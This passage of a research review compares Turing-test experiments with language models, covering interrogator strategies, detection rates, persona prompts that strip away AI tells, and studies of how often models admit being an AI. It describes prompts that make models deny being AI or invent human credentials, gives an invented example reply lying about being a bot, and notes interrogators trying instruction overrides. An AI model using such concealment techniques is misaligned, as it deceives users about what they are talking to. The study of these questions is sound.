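In the 15-minute experiment, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, which is some evidence against an effect of conversation length. But fast typists may differ from slow ones in other ways.

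### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen classified the strategies that interrogators used in the five-minute games. A single game could involve several.

| Strategy | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about daily activities or personal details | 61% |
| Questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asking directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Questions about the witness's situation, such as the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
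| Tests of knowledge and reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Turing's own examples, such as a chess problem and a long addition, were mostly of the least common type. Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer expect such questions to expose a machine, because computers have become so good at them. Social behaviour may now seem harder to imitate.

The most popular approaches were not the most successful. Questions about the weather or human experiences tended to do worst. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learned from a great deal of writing about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe them without having had them.

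Interrogators were most accurate when they made strange remarks, typed nonsense, or tried to override the instructions a model might be following. They tried overrides on the theory that a machine might obey a command that would just puzzle a person. These approaches were fairly rare.

Jones and Bergen warn that the strategies may not be why the interrogators who used them did well, so other people might not benefit from using these strategies. The people who thought of them may have been skilled interrogators who would have done well anyway. Some interrogators may also have started typing nonsense because a witness had already said something odd, especially in games with ELIZA, in which case they were suspicious before they tried the strategy.

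The accuracy figures also combine games against all the machines. A strategy could score well by exposing GPT-4o or ELIZA and still be useless against GPT-4.5 with a persona, the case that matters most for a harder test.

Later in the paper, Jones and Bergen describe attempts to override a model's instructions as consistently more effective, and propose research on whether people could learn such techniques. That research would be worthwhile, but "effective" is too strong for a correlation. An experimenter could test whether a strategy improves accuracy by telling randomly chosen interrogators to use it and comparing their accuracy with everyone else's.

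### How they explained their verdicts

The most common reasons interrogators gave for their decisions, about 27%, concerned a witness's writing style, such as a typing error or more "human" wording. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness avoiding questions. Many interrogators reported only a gut feeling. Knowledge and reasoning came up much less often.

Interrogators were most accurate when they gave one of two kinds of reason for their verdicts. The first was how a witness handled questions, such as whether it answered directly or kept asking questions back. The second was ignorance, where interrogators judged a witness to be human because it made a mistake or didn't know something that "any AI should know".

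A language model therefore has to hide much of what it knows and judge what an ordinary person wouldn't know. Turing anticipated this in 1950 when he had his imagined witness get a sum wrong. In the UC San Diego press release, Bergen says the models succeeded partly because they made the kinds of mistakes people make.

Ignorance is a useful clue only while some machines fail to imitate it. Once a model can convincingly claim not to know the capital of Mongolia, an interrogator who treats ignorance as a sign of a human may start choosing the machine as the human. The interrogators also gave their reasons after deciding, so some of those reasons may be justifications for a choice made on instinct.

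### How adversarial the games were

Rapaport borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In Rapaport's version, an ordinary person holds the friendly conversation and doesn't notice a difference, while an AI expert probes and does. Because these definitions include the result, they exclude an expert who probes hard and still can't tell. But the distinction is useful if it refers only to how people ask questions. By that standard, most of the San Diego games were closer to friendly conversation, although the interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and were supposed to find it.

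The interrogators were not experts. Jones and Bergen found that what participants said they knew about language models had no consistent effect on how well they detected them. But their earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), reported a public two-party test online in which people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, as were people who had played more games.

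*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI imitations of particular people, takes the earlier finding as a hint that imitations become less convincing as interrogators learn more ways to probe. It also says that the published passes came from short conversations with strangers who had not been recruited to be adversarial. That description is accurate, but the hint is weak because the effect of knowledge disappeared in the three-party experiments. Perhaps the public website attracted more enthusiasts, or what they had learned about older models did not help against GPT-4.5.

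Interrogators also had little reason to try hard. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* points out that they received no bonus for a correct answer and took no quiz on the instructions. Its own five-minute games included a bonus and a quiz, and the conversations had 14 messages instead of eight. This suggests incentives can make interrogators more active, though the recruitment and software also differed.

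Participants played at most four games as the interrogator, without feedback and against a different machine each time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that this practice could even make them less accurate, because someone who had spotted one machine might look for the same behaviour in the next. It also states that participants became worse at detection over time. In the published results, the number of games completed made a significant difference only among the Prolific workers, so any such decline wasn't general. Even without feedback, undergraduates who thought they had done well generally had, whereas Prolific workers' estimates of their own accuracy didn't reflect how well they had done.

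The human witnesses were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, as an adversarial test requires, but they too had little to gain from succeeding. Switching between roles might have helped them, because a person who has just been an interrogator knows what interrogators look for. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* instead describes the switching as a source of confusion, since participants received the instructions for both roles together.

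The interrogators' freedom to ask about anything was the most demanding part of the design. They could set a puzzle, change the subject or try to provoke the witness. But they had time for only a few questions, and the message limit made it hard to give a witness a long passage to read or a complicated problem to solve.

Jones and Bergen's proposed changes to future tests would address most of these limits. Longer sessions would give a better idea of whether a model could keep up a deception for as long as some kinds of fraud require. Using experts in AI or psychology as interrogators might show whether anyone can reliably tell people and machines apart.

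The San Diego data can't show whether a few interrogators were excellent. A group that averages no better than chance could include some, but each interrogator gave only four verdicts, and one person in 16 would get all four right by guessing.

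## Experiments in which interrogators caught the model

Interrogators in three other experiments caught the machine much more often than those in San Diego did. In two of these experiments, they identified it in at least 90% of games. The three experiments used older or smaller models, different prompts and different rules, which may explain why their results seem to contradict those from San Diego.

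### A simple test and an enhanced one

In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria of Ariel University in Israel tested one model under two sets of rules. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to live in the United States, have completed more than 1,000 approved tasks and have an approval rate above 99%. These requirements select reliable workers but don't test whether they are practised at catching language models.

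In the simple test, a participant chatted in a single window for two minutes and then decided whether the other party was a human or a machine. The other party was always a machine. Participants earned $0.50 whatever they answered.

In the enhanced test, the interrogator chatted for five minutes with a machine and a person in two windows side by side. The person had to help the interrogator identify the machine, and a right answer earned each of them a $0.50 bonus, which doubled their pay. Each received instructions only for their own role, and a short quiz on the instructions filtered out people who weren't paying attention.

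Both tests used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta with about one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The LLaMa model tested in San Diego has 405 billion. In half of the experiments, the small model had a prompt to imitate a real person by making occasional typing errors, using some slang, hesitating, telling personal anecdotes and never admitting to being an AI.

The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly.

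| | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| With the prompt | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

The enhanced test raised detection by 25 percentage points without the prompt and by 27 with it. The prompt lowered detection by 24 points in the simple test and by 22 in the enhanced one. For this model, one page of instructions affected detection about as much as all the changes to the test combined. The paper's test statistics don't match these counts, but both differences between the simple and enhanced tests remain significant at the 5% level when recalculated.

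The percentages in the two columns measure slightly different things, because a participant who suspected everybody would score 100% in the simple test but only about 50% in the enhanced one. The simple test included no real people, so it didn't measure how often these participants would have judged a real person to be human.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough substitute from a similar experiment. In its five-minute two-party games, interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time. With that figure, the formula from the first section of this report predicts that pairing the small model with a person, and changing nothing else, would raise detection from 44% to about 55% with the prompt and leave it at about 68% without the prompt. The actual figures were 71% and 93%, so the enhanced test probably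 did more than correct for trusting or suspicious participants. Each condition had only about 30 games, so chance could account for part of the remaining gap.

The results cannot show which improvement helped most. The interrogators had a real person to compare with the machine, more time, a reason to try and a partner who was on their side. Rahimov and colleagues emphasise the two windows, but they never tested these without the other changes. They also conclude that a model has difficulty passing as human over time, but they didn't measure whether interrogators became more accurate as a conversation went on.

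Their more ambitious ideas remain proposals. They would like to see:

- interrogators with experience of detecting language models
- human witnesses who are experts in a field such as programming
- much longer conversations, possibly with sound and video
- access to the internet and to other AI systems
- practical tasks, such as building a website.

None of these were part of the enhanced test. Despite the bonus, its interrogators mostly made small talk. With the prompted model, the most common subject was the weather, which came up in 11 of 31 conversations, and 73% of those interrogators were right. In conversations about five less common subjects, including humour and logic, 83% of interrogators were right, but there were only about six of these conversations.

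### Untimed games at the University of Canterbury

The strongest result against a model comes from a New Zealand study, *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *A Rigorous Turing Test*. In 37 three-party games with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, interrogators identified the machine 36 times (97%). Allowing for the small number of games, the true rate is probably at least 86%.

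The games took place in person. The interrogator sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, and could ask anything for as long as they liked. They gave their verdict by sticking a note reading "computer" on one laptop and one reading "human" on the other. Each participant played once, after practising with a simple chatbot and answering a question to check that they understood their role. The researchers discarded games in which somebody had misunderstood their role.

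Interrogators spent an average of 14 minutes on the machine games and 24 minutes on the man-woman games that served as the benchmark. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes, so a five-minute limit would have cut short nearly every conversation. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that experimenters who need a limit use 44 minutes as a good approximation to unlimited time.

Interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* cites this experiment as evidence that longer conversations help interrogators, but Temtsin and colleagues' own analysis doesn't support that. The analysis also doesn't show that time is unimportant. Only one interrogator in the machine games was wrong, so there was almost no variation to explain, and interrogators could stop as soon as they felt sure.

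The high detection rate is more likely due to the machine's instructions than to payment, since participants received course credit or a NZ$10 voucher whether or not the interrogator was right. The prompt described GPT-4-Turbo as a human student at the University of Canterbury and let it invent most of its personality. It also required the model to use no more than two sentences and to write in formal language with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat.

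The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, to imitate the time a person needs to think and type. A language model can't follow this instruction, because it only produces the text and other software controls when the text is sent. Unless that software added a delay, as San Diego's did, fast replies could have revealed the machine.

The prompt was also weak because it didn't mention a Turing test or include any facts about the campus, although the other players came from the same university. The San Diego prompts included both. An interrogator at Canterbury could have asked where to get coffee between lectures, and the model would have had to rely on whatever it had learned in training.

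Temtsin and colleagues screened possible models before the experiment. They rejected any that admitted to being a bot or avoided saying whether they were a man or a woman, and held a ten-exchange conversation to check that the imitation was consistent. They then chose GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. This screening ruled out obvious failures, but unlike Jones and Bergen, they did not first search for the most convincing combination of model and prompt.

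### Ten games on WhatsApp

Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reported a similar detection rate from only ten games. Giunti (2025) describes the procedure in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, a critique that takes its title from Restrepo Echavarría's study. The interrogators, five teachers and five students, chatted on WhatsApp with ChatGPT-4 and a person, one after the other. ChatGPT-4 had the same prompt throughout. The time limit was about seven minutes, though it isn't clear exactly what this covered.

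The interrogators were right nine times out of ten. People who guessed would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so the interrogators could almost certainly do better than chance. But the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Giunti disputes both the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test and the claim that nobody had carried out a serious one before.

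At the end of each game, Restrepo Echavarría asked the interrogators what had given the machine away. They answered that it had responded more intelligently than the person. This suggests that the model failed because it didn't hide its abilities, rather than because the interrogators had found something it couldn't do. A better prompt might have corrected this failure.

### Whether longer conversations expose a model

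Both of these three-party experiments gave interrogators more than five minutes, and the extra time may have helped them catch the model. Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, offer what looks like strong evidence for this. GPT-4 passed for human 52% of the time after three turns, 39% after ten and 13% after 110. A turn is one exchange, in which each side contributes at least one message.

Each model had to imitate a particular real person, and its prompt contained 100 turns of that person's past chats. In the longest condition, which had 110 turns, only the last ten were with a real person. The model had written the first 100 itself, playing both sides of an imaginary conversation, and the researchers had added them to its prompt.

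The judges were 236 volunteers who read finished conversations and could not ask questions of their own. They compared the last ten turns of a conversation between a person and the model with a conversation on the same topic between two people, and decided which one involved a machine. The people chatting with the model were not trying to find out whether it was a machine.

The other two models declined in the same way:

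| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen-110B | 45% | 23% | 1% |

The drop between three and ten turns is evidence that people judge better when they have more to read. The later drop has a different cause, because the judges read only ten turns in both conditions. Each model had become worse at imitating the person after 100 turns of its own writing.

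Much of this deterioration showed in message length. When Claude 3 Sonnet and its partner sent one message at a time, its messages in the longest condition averaged 17 words longer than those of the person it was imitating, and no judge took it for human. When both could send several messages in a row, its messages were only about five words longer, and it passed 11% of the time.

The drift might be smaller in a real conversation, because a person would write about half of the text, which could help keep the style natural. Any model in a two-hour test would still partly imitate its own earlier messages, so small departures from a human style may grow.

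San Diego's 15-minute games, which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed, tested actual conversations. Nothing comparable exists for conversations of an hour or more.

### The experiments side by side

The table gives detection rates, so a higher figure means the machine did worse. Chance is 50% in every row except those for the simple test, which had no human witness.

| Experiment | Model and prompt | Duration | Interrogators | Interface | Detection rate |
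|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, simple | Llama 3.2 1B, no prompt | 2 minutes | Mechanical Turk workers | One chat | 68% |
| Same | Llama 3.2 1B, human-like prompt | 2 minutes | Mechanical Turk workers | One chat | 44% |
| Same, enhanced | Llama 3.2 1B, no prompt | 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk workers with a bonus | Two chats side by side | 93% |
| Same | Llama 3.2 1B, human-like prompt | 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk workers with a bonus | Two chats side by side | 71% |
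| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | No limit; average 14 minutes | University participants, no AI experts | Two laptops | 97% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4, one prompt | About 7 minutes | Teachers and students | WhatsApp chats, one after the other | 90% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4, a real person's chats | 3, 10 and 110 turns | Volunteers | Finished conversations in pairs | 48%, 61% and 87% |
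| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Two chats side by side | 79% |
| Same | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Two chats side by side | 44% |
| Same | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Two chats side by side | 27% |
| Same | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | Prolific workers | Two chats side by side | 41% |

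### Why the three-party results conflict

The most striking disagreement was between the Canterbury and San Diego experiments, which had detection rates of 97% and 27%. The two experiments had several similar features, which are unlikely to explain the difference. In both, the interrogator talked to two witnesses at once, and players could send only one message at a time. Neither recruited experts or rewarded correct answers.

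The extra time is a possible explanation, but probably a minor one. The average game with a machine at Canterbury lasted about 15 minutes, and in San Diego, Prolific workers identified LLaMa only nine percentage points more often in 15-minute games than in five-minute ones.

The age of the model surely matters, but it can't fully explain the high detection rates in earlier three-party tests, which Jones and Bergen describe as results for older models. In two-party games run by Jones and colleagues, interrogators judged GPT-4 with a persona prompt to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The formula converts these rates to a three-party win rate of about 44%. GPT-4-Turbo, which belongs to the same family, won only 3% of its games at Canterbury.

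The formula leaves out the advantage of comparing two witnesses directly, so GPT-4's win rate in a real three-party test might have been lower than 44%. But that advantage would have to be very large to reduce the figure to 3%, so something other than the model and the number of witnesses must have made a difference.

Differences in the prompt are the most likely explanation for the varying results. In Jones and Bergen's earlier online games, GPT-4's success depended substantially on its instructions. Temtsin and colleagues note that three of the eight versions of GPT-4 in that experiment did worse than ELIZA, while the best one succeeded close to 50% of the time. Similarly, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time in a two-party test when it had a persona, but it won only 21% of its three-party games in San Diego without one.

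That last figure also makes the Canterbury result less surprising. Ordinary people with five minutes and no reward caught GPT-4o in 79% of games when it had no persona, and some of their mistakes probably came from inattention. If 46% of verdicts were guesses, as roughly assumed earlier, attentive interrogators must have caught it almost every time. That assumption probably overstates the guessing, but more attentive participants alone could plausibly have raised the rate from 79% to about 97%.

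Canterbury's participants had several reasons to be more attentive than San Diego's. They came to a laboratory, practised beforehand and played a single game, whereas San Diego's played eight in a row online. The Canterbury participants gave only one wrong answer in 37 games, so few of them can have been guessing. But the two experiments differed in model, prompt, setting, preparation and time limit, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the result.

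The enhanced test with Llama 3.2 1B allows a rough comparison of models, because its interrogators had five minutes and two chats side by side, as they did in San Diego. Llama 3.2 1B with its prompt won 29% of its games, while the much larger LLaMa with its persona won 56% in San Diego. The shared side-by-side format can't explain the difference, but the bonus and the quiz may account for some of it.

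The small model with its prompt also did about as well as GPT-4.5 without a persona, which the San Diego undergraduates picked as the human in 28% of games. The two models are very unlikely to be equally capable. A detection rate is therefore weak evidence of a model's abilities unless the quality of its prompt is known.

### Does a harder test defeat the models?

According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, an ordinary language model can pass an easy version of the test but fails a more robust one. This is right for Llama 3.2 1B, which did much worse under the enhanced rules with the same prompt. The experiment was small and used a weak model, but it is more informative than that might suggest because it is the only one in the group that varied the rules and the prompt separately.

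The claim doesn't apply to all models. No test in which interrogators did well combined a model as capable as GPT-4.5 with a persona that had already proved convincing. Models of that kind passed under rules that were harder than the simple test's in two important ways, because the model had a human rival and the conversation was longer. On present evidence, weak models and poor prompts explain most of the detection rates of 90% or more.

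Temtsin and colleagues think GPT-4 may have passed because of social engineering in its prompt. Jones and colleagues gave it the persona of a young person who didn't take the game very seriously. Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance to Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy. Such a character has an excuse for short answers, mistakes and ignorance.

This criticism is reasonable if the aim is to measure intelligence, but not if it is to find out whether interrogators can catch a machine. It also suggests a harder test, in which an interrogator with two hours could refuse to accept "idk" as an answer and keep returning to the question, while a human witness who wanted to be recognised would try to reply. The persona's advantage might then disappear, though none of these experiments tested this.

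A pass with one prompt shows that a model can pass under those conditions. But a model that fails with one prompt might pass with another, so the experimenter has to try several good prompts before concluding that it can't pass. Restrepo Echavarría used one prompt, and Temtsin and colleagues report only one, so their results apply to the models only as they were prompted.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by testing LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta has released for others to run, at Canterbury with each prompt. It would play some games with San Diego's persona, updated with local information, and others with Canterbury's formal prompt. If interrogators caught it nearly every time with both prompts, the likely cause would be the test conditions. If they caught it that often only with the formal prompt, the likely cause would be the prompt. Playing 37 games with each would be enough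 to distinguish a detection rate of 97% from one near 50%.

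## Writing style and self-disclosure: how a default assistant gives itself away

Prompts matter so much in these experiments because companies train language models to be assistants, a role that doesn't require passing as a person. This training leaves habits that can identify a model within a few messages. Unless a prompt suppresses them, an interrogator doesn't need to look for anything subtler.

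### Three kinds of tell

A tell is a feature of a witness's messages that gives away whether it is a machine. A default assistant, meaning a model without a persona, has three main kinds:

- **Self-disclosure.** The model states that it is an AI, whether or not anyone has asked.
- **Assistant style.** It writes long, polite, neatly punctuated replies without typing errors, and often ends by offering more help.
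- **Excess ability.** It knows things that few people know, or answers faster than a person could.

The table shows an invented exchange in which a default assistant displays all three, and the same exchange with the tells removed.

| Interrogator's question | Default assistant | Tells removed | Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| hey hows your evening going | It's going well, thank you for asking! I hope you're having a pleasant evening too. Is there anything you'd like to talk about? | alright, ate way too much pasta | Assistant style |
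| who was king of sweden in 1700 | Charles XII, who reigned from 1697 until his death in 1718. | no clue. gustav something? | Excess ability |
| are you a bot | Yes, I'm an AI language model. | lol no are you | Self-disclosure |

The disguised replies require different things of a model. Dropping the capital letters is easy. Making a convincing wrong guess about the Swedish king is harder, because it has to be one a person might make. The last reply requires the model to lie.

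Some messages contain more than one tell. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) describes a live test on a phone app in which each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. The judges identified the machine every time. One of its replies was a stock statement that it was unable to answer questions about politics. Few people would decline a question that way, and the wording comes close to disclosing that the speaker is an AI. The model's command of physics and chemistry jargon was another clue.

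### How often models admit to being an AI

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured self-disclosure by asking six models 20 versions of the question "Are you an AI?" The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, one model each from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and EVI, a voice model from Hume that the team also tested in text. Each model answered every question ten times under each of 35 sets of instructions, which gave 7,000 written replies per model.

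| Instructions | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Close to 100% for most models; much lower for EVI |
| Be a person with a given name, age and sex | Under 50% for most models |
| Be that person and never break character | Lower still |
| Be that person and never say you are an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

The second row is the most surprising, because those instructions didn't ask the model to hide anything. A name, age and sex were enough to make most of the models stop disclosing more than half the time. Adding a 200-word description of the character generally lowered the disclosure rate further.

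These figures may overstate how well a persona would keep a model from being detected in a Turing test. Gausen and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it was explicit, so evasions went into the same category as flat denials. One model, for example, answered that it didn't really "identify" as anything, which an interrogator would probably take as an admission that it was an AI.

The researchers also added the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions for GPT-4o and EVI. When the instructions also told the model never to say it was an AI, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero.

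In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 open-weight models. Each model answered four questions about its expertise, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge. None of the questions asked about AI. With no persona, or with instructions to be an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of replies. When Diep assigned them a human profession, the average fell to 36%.

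Disclosure rates varied widely by profession. Models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI in 60% of replies, compared with 34% for a small business owner, 27% for a classical musician and 24% for a neurosurgeon. Some models playing the neurosurgeon described attending a medical school and completing a surgical residency, though they had done neither. However, each profession had only one prompt, and the neurosurgeon's was more emphatic, mentioning 25 years of experience at top medical centres, so the wording may matter more than the job.

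Diep found that a model's size did little to predict how often it disclosed that it was an AI. Average disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 3% to 74%, and models of similar size could differ widely.

Diep also tried three changes to the neurosurgeon prompt, which had a disclosure rate of 23% in this second experiment:

- Telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised the rate to 67%.
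- Telling it always to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%.
- Telling it that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12%.

For most of these models, general honesty evidently didn't settle whether an assigned character should admit to being a machine. Specific permission to admit it had a much larger effect, though the change in individual models ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of nearly 90.

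The rate below 1.5% is the important result for a Turing test, since anyone entering a model in a serious test would tell it not to admit to being an AI. One sentence of instructions is enough to make a model deny it, with no extra training.

A small risk per question could still add up over two hours. If a model admitted to being an AI in 1.5% of its answers and each answer were independent, an interrogator who asked 50 times would have a 53% chance of getting at least one admission. The true risk is probably lower, because 1.5% is an upper limit and a model that has already denied being an AI has that denial in its context when it answers again.

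Diep's conversations give some reason to doubt that. The neurosurgeons disclosed in only 4% of replies to the opening question, so the rate for the next three questions must have averaged about 31%. But those questions were about the model's reasoning, its limitations and how it could justify its beliefs, so their subject may have prompted the disclosures. Gausen and colleagues asked only one question per conversation. Neither study tested Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and neither measured what happens when someone keeps asking for an hour.

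### The legal duty to disclose

The EU's AI Act now requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Providers are the organisations that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name.

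The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly. The San Diego experiments support that view, because participants knew that one of two witnesses was a machine and still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in most games.

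Article 50 doesn't require a model to say it is an AI when asked. A clear notice on the screen at the start of a conversation would appear to satisfy it, even if the model then claimed to be a 20-year-old called Jane. The law therefore does little to help interrogators, who see the messages without any such notice.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, so that it always admits to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. A business that uses the model could leave out an on-screen label, and a phone call can't show one. The researchers considered a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model identify itself, but rejected it partly because attackers would know which phrase to train a model to ignore.

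If developers could make a model always admit to being an AI when asked, whatever its prompt said, an interrogator could win a Turing test with one direct question. Interrogators asked such a question in 19% of the San Diego games.

### How prompts removed the tells

Researchers learned to suppress all three kinds of tell during Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party tests. In one of these, a public online experiment in 2023, interrogators judged GPT-4 human in only 6% of games with its worst prompt and about 50% with its best. The worst version played only 18 games and the best played 855, because the software gave more games to versions that were doing well.

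The best prompt, codenamed Dragon, addressed each tell. It described a young, slightly sassy person who had heard about the game on TikTok and wasn't going to try very hard to seem human. The character typed mostly in lower case, rarely used punctuation and never wrote a full sentence when a word or two would do. It was bad at maths, spoke only a few listed languages and didn't mind admitting that it didn't know things.

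Jones and Bergen compared a few prompts that differed mainly in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they specified. In each comparison, the prompt that specified more mistakes did better. The Dragon prompt specified some mistakes and scored 50%, while a version that specified few scored 35%. Another pair scored 24% with a few mistakes and 20% with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

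But more informality wasn't always better. The Dragon prompt was a slightly more restrained version of one that had scored 39%. Interrogators who judged a witness to be a machine, rightly or wrongly, complained that witnesses were too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and that their grammar was too good or unconvincingly bad. Jones and Bergen found it hard to say why a prompt worked, and similar edits to other prompts didn't help.

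Jones and colleagues adapted the Dragon prompt for a more controlled experiment in 2024, in which 500 people recruited online each played a single game. GPT-4 was judged human by 54% of interrogators and GPT-3.5 by 50%, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. GPT-3.5's result is the more remarkable because it had scored 14% with the Dragon prompt in the public experiment, although in only 28 games. The later test used a newer version of GPT-3.5, a revised prompt and different participants, any of which could have helped.

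Software slowed the machine's replies, as it later did in San Diego. In the 2023 experiment it delayed each reply by about a second plus 0.3 seconds per character, with some random variation, so a 100-character message took at least half a minute to arrive. Interrogators could take slow replies as a sign of either a human or a machine. In 2024, one was completely sure that GPT-4 was human because it seemed to have taken a while to Google Addis Ababa. Another was just as sure that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies were slow.

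With the most obvious tells gone, interrogators still relied mainly on style. In 2024, 43% of the reasons they gave concerned style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone, while only 10% concerned knowledge and reasoning. When they judged GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a real person to be an AI, they most often said that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. A persona can therefore introduce its own tells, although one doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in San Diego.

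### What a classifier still finds

A model prompted well enough to convince interrogators may still leave other traces in its text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell human writing from machine writing. If the two kinds of writing were indistinguishable, the classifier would be right 50% of the time.

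Nine language models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each time imitating the person, or the group of similar accounts, that had actually replied. Eight were small, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, and the ninth had 70 billion. The researchers gave them more help in stages:

1. A plain request for a reply.
2. A description of the user's personality, interests and way of writing.
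3. Ten of the user's own earlier replies as examples.
4. Earlier posts by the user on related subjects.
5. Fine-tuning, which means further training, on the collected human replies.

When the models were given only the description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The description did not make the models harder to detect than the plain request did, and it made some slightly easier to detect. Adding examples of the user's writing lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding the related posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made several models that already had assistant training harder to detect, but it made some of the others easier to detect.

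The researchers then had each model write 20 replies to every post and used a second program to pick the one that looked most human. This usually lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but it was still right about 70–80% of the time.

An interrogator would be unlikely to check the remaining differences. Before the extra help, many models could be identified on X by the number of hashtags and emojis they used. Afterwards, average word length became the strongest single clue on all three platforms. Emotional tone, including toxicity and the amount of positive or negative feeling in a reply, also still distinguished people from machines.

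Models with assistant training were generally easier to detect than versions without it. Pagan and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model's style more regular. If so, assistant style comes partly from the same training that makes chatbots useful. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the best small ones, but one model of that size is weak evidence about scale, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

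Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between sounding human and matching what people meant. They used a program to represent each reply's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared the machine's reply with the person's actual one. The closest possible match scores 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. The help that made replies harder to detect also lowered the typical score, for instance from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

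The researchers could also choose among the 20 candidates by comparing their meaning with that of the person's real reply, which a machine wouldn't have in an actual conversation.

| How the reply was chosen | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, no choice | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

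Replies chosen for their meaning were not consistently harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what a person would say are competing goals.

That conclusion may be too strong. The most human-looking reply was also the closest in meaning in roughly 5–10% of cases, and choosing at random would produce a match 5% of the time. If the two qualities worked against each other, matches should be rarer than chance. They appear mostly unrelated instead. The fall in scores when the models received more help is better evidence of a conflict.

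The trade-off would matter most for a machine imitating a particular person, as in the game where interrogators tried to recognise a friend. In an ordinary Turing test, nobody knows what the witness ought to have said, so if the question is about lunch, "pasta" works as well as "soup" if the machine's later answers are consistent with it.

The classifier's 70–80% accuracy is also for a single sentence, and a conversation provides many. If it were right 75% of the time about each message and its errors were independent, a majority verdict on 11 messages, about the number each witness sent in San Diego's 15-minute games, would be right 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower because errors would tend to repeat. A person who writes like a machine in one message may do so in the next. The classifier was also trained on thousands of labelled replies from the model it was judging, far more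 labelled examples than any interrogator has had.

### What a failure or a pass shows

A model that fails because it says it is an AI may still be able to imitate a person. Diep distinguishes between a model's capacity to disclose and how consistently it does so, and the same distinction applies to concealment. In Gausen and colleagues' test, the same models went from nearly always saying they were AI to almost never saying so when the instructions changed.

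A failed Turing test can be a misleading measure of a model's ability. Judges in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* identified GPT-3.5 as the machine every time, yet interrogators in the 2024 experiment judged it human half the time. The formula from the first section converts the 2024 result to a win rate of about 42% in a three-party test. The formula is rough, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model, but a gap between 0% and 42% is hard to explain by a lack of ability.

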